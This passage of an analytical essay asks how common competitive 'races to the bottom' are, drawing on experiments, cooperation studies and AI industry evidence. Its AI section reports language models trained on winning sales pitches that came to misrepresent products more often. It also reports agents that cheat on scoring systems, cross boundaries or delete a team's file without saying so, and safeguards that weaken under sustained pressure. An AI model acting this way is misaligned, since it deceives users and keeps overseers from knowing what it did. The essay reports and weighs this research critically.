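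This explanation came after the results, and it is easy to describe any setting to fit it. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* fits less well. It found that competition deters corporate misconduct, and that firms under competitive pressure spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, even though few customers know how often a supplier's workers get hurt. The study also found that firms lost ground to rivals after misconduct only when they faced competitive pressure, which may help to explain this.

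Examples from individual industries can't show how common either result is. The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in a 2004 essay that competition spreads conduct that people condemn. His examples were child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He chose them because people already complained about them, so his list has the same problem as Alexander's. He added that competition may improve behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people can better afford to be ethical.

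### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experiments can separate the effect of competition from other differences between industries, but researchers still have to choose what kind of competition to study. In one influential experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs produced conflicting evidence on whether the market caused the difference.

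For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to propose an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had to compare a group that competed with one that didn't, use real money and avoid deception. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 90 groups. They reported all 45 results, so no experiment was left out because its result was disappointing.

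The teams had very different ideas of competition and morality:

- In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10p a correct answer. In the competing group, anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent got another 70p. The team measured how much people lied.
- In another, people moved sliders on a screen, and in the competing group the fastest of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.
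- In a third, groups of four encoded words as numbers, and the competing groups received symbolic medals. Each person could then pay a little to increase or reduce the others' money.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.085 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If people who had not competed gave an average of 20p to charity, with a standard deviation of 20p, those who had competed would give an average of 18.3p. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not competed would behave better about 52 times out of 100.

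The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −0.147 to −0.022, so the effect is probably not zero, but it might be smaller than it looks. In four designs, more people seem to have dropped out of one group than the other, and without those designs the estimate shrinks to about −0.065. The teams also rated one another's designs, and there was no clear effect in the better-rated half.

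The results varied much more than chance would explain. By the teams' own analyses, eight experiments found at least suggestive evidence that competition harms moral behaviour, two found that it helps, and 35 found neither. A writer who wanted to show that competition corrupts people could cite eight randomised experiments with about 400 participants each and omit the other 37.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect of competition varies between experimental designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs, regardless of sample size. In about a quarter, it would worsen behaviour by at least what researchers call a small effect.

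This makes any single experiment a poor guide to the general question. With 400 participants, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 0.21 either way. Differences between designs nearly double that margin, so a single experiment drawn from this pool could easily find anything from −0.48 to 0.31. More participants would not help much, since even an experiment with an unlimited number could find anything from −0.42 to 0.25. Averaging the results of about 21 designs of this size would reduce the margin of error to the size of the effect.

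Neither the type of moral behaviour nor the type of competition explained much of the variation. Huber and colleagues also compared designs by whether behaving badly helped people win. It did in 26 of the 45 designs, as lying did in the puzzle game. The other 19 tested whether competing made people less generous afterwards. Alexander's principle applies only to the first group. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two groups gave different results, but 45 designs are too few to rule out a real difference.

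The participants were also strangers who competed online for small sums, and nobody went out of business. The effect could be much larger where competition eliminates those who keep to a standard.

### How often players keep cooperating

Firms usually face the same rivals for years, which should help them hold to a standard, because a firm that cheats this month can expect its rivals to cheat next month. Ricón and Mowshowitz both rely on this when they say that people often solve repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers to see how often players cooperate. In nearly all of these experiments, a random draw after every round decided whether the same pair would play another. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people under 32 combinations of payoffs and chances of another round.

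Suppose we rescale the payoffs so that joint cooperation pays 1 a round and joint defection pays 0. Let *g* be the extra that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, *ℓ* the loss from cooperating with a defector, and *δ* the chance of another round. If both players cooperate until one defects, and defect forever after that, cooperating is worth 1 ÷ (1 − *δ*) on average. Defecting is worth 1 + *g*, once. Cooperation can therefore last if

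*δ* ≥ *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

Two owners with the payoffs from Alexander's lake would have *g* = *ℓ* = 299 ÷ 700, or about 0.43, so they could sustain cooperation if the chance of another month were at least 30%. Each would still have to trust the other enough to start. With a 90% chance of another month, an owner should cooperate if he thinks the other is at least 5% likely to. With a 50% chance, that minimum rises to 43%.

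With a thousand owners, trust is much harder to justify. Even if each of the other 999 cooperated 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them did so in a given month would be only 37%. Owners who punished any defection by defecting forever would soon ruin the lake.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical model predicts how many people cooperate in the first round for payoffs close to the lake's (*g* = *ℓ* = 0.5). People played a series of games, usually with a different partner each time, so the columns show what they learned.

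| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, however likely they are to meet again. With experience, players cooperate less when they are unlikely to meet again and more when they are likely to. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had started by cooperating, so a few bad encounters can spread mistrust.

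Repeated meetings do not guarantee cooperation. By the fifteenth game, 53% of players started by cooperating in settings where cooperation can last in theory, against 17% in other settings. In the seventh game, 86% cooperated when the temptation and the risk were both low, while hardly anyone did when cooperating with a defector was very costly. Researchers chose these payoffs to test theories, so we cannot infer from the overall average how often people cooperate in ordinary life.

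Firms that expect to close or leave a market have different incentives. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so by the usual theory nobody should cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel pooled earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that initial cooperation depends on the details of the game, which this theory does not predict. Cooperation tends to collapse near the end.

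### Strangers and borrowers

If competition steadily made people less willing to cooperate, cooperation might have declined over the decades. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants, in which Americans could gain at a group's or partner's expense. Cooperation rose slightly over that period, according to VU Amsterdam, where some of the researchers work. When players could contribute any part of their money, the researchers counted the share they gave as the cooperation rate.

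*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a replication with Chinese data, using 254 studies with 29,249 participants from 1999 to 2019. Cooperation rose more than it had in the United States, and in a third of the time. The rise went along with higher incomes, more university education and more people living in cities, which usually come with more market competition, but many other things changed in those decades too.

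Both analyses mostly cover students playing for small sums in laboratories, and students may have become more cooperative in such games without firms becoming kinder. Still, the analyses don't support the idea that growing competition has made people less cooperative.

The newest field evidence is less encouraging. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups of about five, and if a group did not repay in full, none of its members could borrow again. Each member therefore wanted the loan repaid but preferred that others pay more of it. The members knew one another, faced the same problem every month and used shame and social pressure against those who did not pay, so the groups had most of the conditions that theorists recommend for cooperation.

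Repayment started high and fell month by month. When a group got a new loan, repayment jumped by about 4 percentage points, although the members and rules were nearly the same. Then it fell again, faster with each new loan. Of the 1,589 groups that began, 197 lasted through five loans, and they showed the same pattern, so weak groups dragging down the average don't fully explain it.

Sabin and colleagues rule out the usual explanation that people learn to be selfish, because groups that gradually stopped paying lost access to credit they wanted. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Before each new loan, staff reminded them of what they owed one another. The reminders cost little and worked every time, but they wore off sooner as the years went on.

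## Competition between AI developers

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable AI systems. A careful company tests each new system for dangerous behaviour and fixes what it finds before release. That takes time and money, so a company that skips some of the work can release sooner. Some fear that the companies will match one another's shortcuts until little safety work is left, even if all of them would rather be careful.

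### How writers make the case

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that powerful AI is quicker and easier to build if the builder ignores safety. It warns, "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first." ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far surpasses people. According to the paper, if the United States and China both badly want to be first, they will leave less time to work out how to control such a system and will move money away from safety research. Officials afraid of falling behind might then tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control. The paper accepts that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but considers this difficult between sovereign states.

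These steps describe what developers in a race would do. As evidence of what actual developers do, the paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This shows that some developers are careless, but not that competition made them careless. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary would skip safety work even without competitors.

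Much of the remaining argument relies on models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) lists the ones people usually cite, starting with a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In these models, being first can be worth so much that a developer gains by cutting corners on safety, even though this makes a disaster more likely. The paper also reviews evidence from other kinds of contest. Competition speeds up innovation in some conditions and slows it in others. In tournament experiments, people often gamble more when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the results depend on the details.

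Direct evidence about technological races remains limited. Models of these races can't fill that gap, because they assume the incentives that are in dispute. Richardson's model of arms races has the same limitation, since whether spending levels off or grows without limit depends on values that researchers have to measure.

### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han tried to provide some direct evidence with an online experiment, analysing data from 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 units and Safe earned 0.6.

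From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race.

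| What the two players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

The game is a multipolar trap when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. A player whose rival always chooses Safe can take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, but if both always choose Unsafe, they both end up far worse off. With a maximum risk of 10% there is no trap, because two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who never do.

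Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, perhaps because a single Unsafe round against a Safe rival was worth nearly the same in both (103 units and 99). Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later to test a prediction of their model.

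They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices people made from the second round on. A pattern found this way is more likely to be a coincidence than one the researchers predicted, so it needs a second experiment to confirm it.

Players' clearest tendency was to choose Unsafe after their rival did. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time.

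The paper takes its title from a weaker result. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

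We also don't need a fear of losing to explain why players who were behind took more risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe without risking one and earn more in every round. An AI company in last place isn't protected in this way, because its system can do harm whatever the company's position in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han also wrote a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. It fitted the experiment best when this copying was weak. A player who saw someone else earning 50 units more would switch to that player's strategy only 62% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers chose the model's four strategies after seeing the patterns in the data, so the fit is not independent evidence for them.

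A more basic limit of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that every participant had a rival and only the risk varied. Unsafe paid more than Safe in every round, so some people would probably have chosen it even without a rival. To measure the rival's effect, the researchers would need a comparison group with the same choices and a prize but nobody to beat. Each of the 45 experiments that Huber and colleagues collected had such a group, and the results still differed so much between designs that one more experiment could not have settled the general question.

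Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a reckless company would harm people who had no say. The experiment doesn't show whether players would have been more or less careful with other people's money.

### Language models trained to win customers

Competition could also change how an AI system behaves once it is on the market. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each write two sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by a third model, picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its own winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign statements for election candidates and with social media posts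 about the news.

According to the paper's abstract, the trained model had 6.3% higher sales and 14.0% more deceptive marketing than the same model before training. "Sales" means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie. To measure deception, another model compared 1,024 pitches with the original product descriptions and flagged those that misrepresented the product.

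| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

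The abstract pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation of products, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before, and the version that did so 14.0% more often gained 5.9 points. In the abstract's election figures, the 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric are Qwen's. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained with one method.

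The rise in deceptive sales pitches is also tiny in absolute terms. It went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand, and chance could easily produce a difference that small with this sample size. El and Zou report that the judge gave similar results across three runs, which shows only that the judge is consistent. A different set of products might have reversed the result.

The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated readers, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across all the tasks, models and kinds of training,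 the harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, though many of those increases were too small to mean much individually.

El and Zou checked their simulated judges against people. In 925 choices between pitches from trained and untrained versions of Llama, human participants preferred the trained version's pitch 520 times (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. The simulation therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to which pitch people like, at least for one model and one task. Human reviewers also tested the accuracy of the model that flagged deception.

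The experiment lacks a comparison that isolates competition. During training, the two pitches came from the same model, so no seller lost a customer to a rival. A monopolist who wanted to sell more phone cases could train its model the same way. Qwen's pitches became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, which suggests another explanation for the deception. Perhaps any further training on a model's own writing makes it slightly less accurate. El and Zou could have tested this by training a copy on pitches picked at random.

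Customers chose between pitches without seeing the original product description, so they could not tell an invented silicone case from a real one. The result therefore fits the pattern seen in garages and hospitals, where competition protects only the qualities that customers want and can check.

One result in the tables does look like Alexander's principle. When El and Zou set the two trained versions of Llama against each other, one won 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%. If both sellers train their models, neither gains much on the other, and both misrepresent their products slightly more often than before. A race to the bottom would produce this pattern, though the sacrifice here may be too small to measure.

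### Anecdotes on both sides

People who argue about real companies mostly cite anecdotes, like those in this table. Anyone who follows the industry could add more to either column.

| Subject | A standard fell | A standard held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing new models | OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows looser safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after internal safety tests |
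| Written safety rules | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own | The same four and xAI published fuller safety frameworks |
| Military work | The same four reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract |

The clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company loosen its rules when a rival is laxer, which is half of an asymmetric response, but the company may never use it. In the other OpenAI story, which Reuters reported in September 2026, the company gave up a planned release while its rivals kept selling theirs. We can't tell from outside how much it lost through the delay.

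Most of the other entries come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and that funded some of Han's research. The index's reviewers regard the weakened promises as the companies changing the standards they are judged by. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

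Some of the companies cited their competitors to explain the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three would require several well-funded companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and none promises to go first.

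This resembles the contract that Ricón proposed for the fish farms, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. That contract needed a court to fine anyone who broke it, and no such court exists for AI companies in rival countries. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Still, a company that offers to stop if the others do has at least described the problem as a multipolar trap, and the offer could be sincere.

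As with the sweatshop owners, we can check whether competition is the reason by asking whether the companies support rules that bind everyone. A company that cuts safety work only because its competitors do should support such rules. The institute reports that reassuring public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the positions those companies take on legislation, and it urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to bring their lobbying into line with their safety commitments. If the institute is right, competition isn't the whole reason for the retreat. A company could also have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, for instance that a state law would bind it but not its foreign rivals.

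The anecdotes about rising standards have other explanations too. Five companies published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and several American states, so they may have been responding to the law. The change in military policy is the table's best example of standards falling to match the laxest, because four companies that had banned military work joined xAI and Mistral, a French company, in seeking it. But some people think a company can work for its country's armed forces without lowering its standards, and the four companies may have changed their policies because governments offered them contracts.

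### Who cheats, and how often

To get beyond anecdotes, we need the same measurement for many developers. The security company Gray Swan published one in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the company tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, running each variant five times. The company counted how often an agent cheated by fooling the scoring system, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so.

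| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The developers' models cheat at clearly different rates, which wouldn't happen if the developers had already matched one another's sacrifices. The rates vary almost as much within a single company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who made a model doesn't tell us much about how it behaves. Google's and Anthropic's higher-numbered models also cheated less than their lower-numbered ones, which is the opposite of what a race to the bottom would produce, although Gemini 3.8 Flash may be a cheaper kind of model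 than the Gemini 4 ones.

The numbers are rough. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may be close to that of several other models. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan pays for its public tests, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the same main figures and adds that the open-weight models at the bottom came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

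The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something similar earlier in the year. It had another AI model review records of its cybersecurity tests and flag attempts to break the rules. In the July results, reported by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). The rates for the two Anthropic models were lower, at 9.1% and 7.8%. All the true rates are probably higher than these because the reviewing model misses some attempts.

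These three OpenAI models cheated at similar rates, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In Gray Swan's later test, the newest OpenAI model cheated less often than Anthropic's best. The tasks and definitions of cheating differed between the tests, so the change might be due as much to the tests as to the models.

Paying customers also notice cheating. A company that hires an agent to tidy its files doesn't want it to change anything else, so developers have good commercial reasons to reduce cheating, just as English hospitals had reason to improve once patients could choose between them. We can therefore learn little from the results about precautions that customers can't see and don't pay for, such as protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Gray Swan did find that safeguards against helping someone make chemical or biological weapons weakened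 under sustained pressure.

### Report cards

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of that ground and has appeared in four editions. In the latest edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to plans for preventing a catastrophe. The institute averages the panel's grades into an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D. The grades for 2024 come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

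| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
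| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies that the panel graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four went down, three stayed the same and one went up. The pattern is almost the reverse of a race to the bottom, in which the strict companies should sink towards the lax ones. Three of the four that fell were already near the bottom, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind held steady, and the gap between the best and the worst has widened. The fourth, OpenAI, could have fallen only slightly, because a score of 2.3 would have earned it another C+. Someone looking for a race to the bottom could cite the totals and leave out these details.

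Over the longer period, the leading companies improved. In 2024 only Anthropic received a C, and two years later OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached that grade. Meta has risen from an F to a D+.

Changes in the index account for some of these movements. For the 2026 edition, the institute added one indicator on how companies respond to serious incidents and another on military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Both indicators belong to the same one of the six areas, so losing a full grade in that area would lower a company's overall score by about 0.17 points. That is more than enough to explain OpenAI's fall, but not DeepSeek's, which was at least half a point. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about it.

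The experts grade mainly what companies choose to publish, so a secretive but careful company would score badly. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, but a reader who opposes such a ban would not count this as a safety standard. The panel may also have become stricter as AI systems have grown more powerful. The institute instructs the panel to apply absolute standards, but a test that was thorough for a 2024 model may seem inadequate for a 2026 one.

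The grades are lowest for plans to keep AI that matches or surpasses people under control. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in this area in the winter edition. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. This is the work that customers are least able to judge, so we would expect low grades if competition erodes only the qualities that customers can't see. We would expect them just as much if the problem were very hard and nobody had yet solved it.

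### Nine companies and two years

With so few companies, chance can produce a convincing pattern. Five of the eight companies changed their grade between the last two editions. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been a 19% chance of at least four going down. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a pattern, because the same panel graded all the companies in the same month, and stricter reviewing that month would have lowered every grade.

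The studies of American states could separate the influence of rivals from a nationwide trend because they covered many years and dozens of states, some with strict neighbours and some with lax ones. The AI companies all face much the same rivals, news and new laws. If they all relax a rule in the same year, they may be copying one another, or they may all be reacting to a new president or an offer of military contracts. No comparable group of AI developers works without competitors, so we can't estimate the general trend and subtract it.

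AI companies may also cut back on safety work that nobody measures. Governments that agreed on a minimum corporate tax began competing through tax credits, and American states that couldn't lower federal pollution standards could still send fewer inspectors. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A company could halve the staff who carry out its published safety framework without changing the framework itself, and its grade from the institute might not change for years.

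Two years is also a short time in which to detect this kind of decline. The share of overfished stocks grew by only about half a percentage point a year, less than a single change in FAO's counting method could add or remove, so comparing 1974 with 1976 would not have revealed the trend. AI companies move much faster than fishing fleets, but the methods used to grade them change nearly as fast.

The base rate of races to the bottom is the share of markets in which they occur. The nine companies are all in one market, so even if perfect records showed that they were in a race to the bottom, that would add only one case to the count.

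## How to measure how common such races are

To estimate how common races to the bottom are, researchers would have to draw competitive settings at random and count the races among them. FAO does something close to this for fish stocks, but a test of the general claim would also have to cover markets, governments and armies. The two sides would first have to agree on what "pervasive" means, for example that races occur in at least half of the settings where they could happen.

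### Drawing settings at random

We can count competitive settings once we specify who competes, for what, where and in which years. "Garages in Buffalo that competed for emissions tests from 2015 to 2025" is one setting. Capitalism, the fifth example on Alexander's list, would have to be split into many thousands of settings. The years matter because almost any standard will fall if researchers wait long enough.

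The researchers then need a sampling frame, the full list from which they draw cases. Nobody has one for competition in general, but the researchers could combine partial lists, such as industries by region, rival states and fish stocks. These lists should date from the start of the period being studied, to avoid survivorship bias.

Suppose the joined list has 9,000 local markets, 900 fish stocks and 100 pairs of rival states. The researchers draw 82 of each, and find races in about 10% of the markets, 40% of the stocks and 20% of the rivalries. The plain average is 23%. But markets make up nine tenths of the list, so the estimate should weight each kind by its share, which gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.09 × 40% + 0.01 × 20%, or 12.8%. Drawing equal numbers makes the three kinds easier to compare, but widens the margin of error for the whole list from about four percentage points to six.

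Psychologists have found a way to sample situations without first listing them. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, sent 139 Dutch couples messages at random moments, seven times a day for a week. Each person described the latest situation they had been in with their partner, however trivial. Of 6,766 situations, they rated only 7.25% above the middle of the scale for conflict of interests. In a second study, 284 people reported on 7,248 situations with anyone, including colleagues and strangers, and their interests were compatible in most of those too. Earlier research had concentrated on situations like the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they pose the greatest challenge to cooperation.

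People's ratings of their own week tell us little about firms or armies, but the same method could be adapted to study them. Researchers could message randomly chosen workers and ask what their employer competes for and against whom. Large employers would come up more often, so each response would have to be weighted in inverse proportion to the employer's size.

### Settings where no race was possible

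In a draw for free concert tickets with one entry per person, people compete for something scarce, but nobody can improve their chances by giving anything up. Counting thousands of such draws would make races look rare. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to include cases where an outcome did not occur only if it was possible. For example, someone testing a theory of revolutions learns little from the United States in 1900.

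To measure how common races to the bottom are, it is reasonable to include every setting where a competitor could have gained by sacrificing the value if nothing had restrained it. This includes garages in a city with strict inspectors, because without inspections they could win customers by passing cars that pollute too much. The invented figures below show how the base rate changes if researchers apply other rules to the same 1,000 settings.

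| Settings the researchers count | Number | Races | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Only those where a competitor could gain by sacrificing the value | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| As above, minus those where law or agreement restrains competitors | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| As above, minus those where customers' wishes or spare resources do | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The 20% is the figure we want. The last two rows exclude settings where a restraint worked, so they come close to the tautology that races happen wherever nothing stops them. A setting should be excluded if a physical limit rules out any sacrifice, because no race is possible there. A limit that only stops the decline partway is a restraint, so the setting should still be counted.

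The possible gain is also a matter of degree. Mahoney and Goertz tell researchers to choose a cut-off and justify it, and say it is often fairly high in practice. *Appendix F*, which applies their rule to cases of government intervention, objects that any cut-off is subjective, and finds that using the median or the average would remove only a negligible number of cases. It adds that leaving irrelevant cases in does little harm, because they only make a real relationship look weaker. That is a fair defence for testing a cause but not for measuring a base rate, which halves if researchers double their list with settings where no race could have happened.

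Scholars of war have faced this problem for decades, and many study only "relevant" pairs of states, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Lemke and Reed (2001), in *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads*, asked whether this threatens the conclusions of such studies, since the relevant pairs are not a random sample of all pairs. The choice of pairs can greatly change the rate. A world of 190 countries has 17,955 pairs. If 1,800 are relevant, and 18 of those clash in a year while no others do, the rate is 1% of relevant pairs but 0.1% of all pairs.

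*Political Irrelevance, Democracy, and the Limits of Militarized Conflict* argues against dropping the other pairs of states, because distance does not reduce conflict enough to justify it. A study of races could likewise keep the doubtful settings, record how much a competitor stood to gain in each, and report the base rate at several cut-offs for that gain.

### Deciding that a standard fell

The researchers need evidence from before the period that the competitors valued what they later lost. They should also choose one main value to track in each setting in advance. If they track five values and each has a 5% chance of seeming to fall by luck, about 23% of settings will show at least one apparent fall.

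The researchers also need to define a fall. For example, they could require that the standard drop by at least 20% and stay down for three years, and that the competitors show the asymmetric response. A full race to the bottom also has to reach a floor, such as a legal minimum, so partial falls should go in a separate column.

In research on shared resources, whether a case counts as a success can depend on how success is defined. *Defining Success in the Commons* (Barnett, Partelow and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 45 works that each drew together many cases, and found seven kinds of success, including the condition of the resource, users' incomes and users' say in the rules. Of the 45 works, 21 used only one kind, most often the condition of the resource, and only 19 mentioned whom the success was for. A forest can recover while the people around it do badly. The paper mentions a community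 forest in Mawlyngbna, India, where the ecology and institutions were robust but there was inequality within the community.

Their best example is an oyster cooperative in Connemara, Ireland. Two later reviews recorded it as a failure because it set out to rebuild the native oyster stock and did not. But it also had a hidden objective, to keep fish farms from spreading into important fishing grounds, and it achieved that. The fishers would have seen a successful defence of a common resource, even though someone who looked only at the oysters would see a ruined one.

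Even with a fixed definition, people read the same case differently. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (2016), Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues describe how their team recoded 69 cases from the 2010 review of Ostrom's principles. Usually three people read each case and answered 57 questions about it. The earlier review had defined success as long-term environmental management, but most cases described only a short period, so the team counted a case as a success if people used the resource sustainably and without conflict. Some cases had plenty of social data but hardly any biological data, or the reverse.

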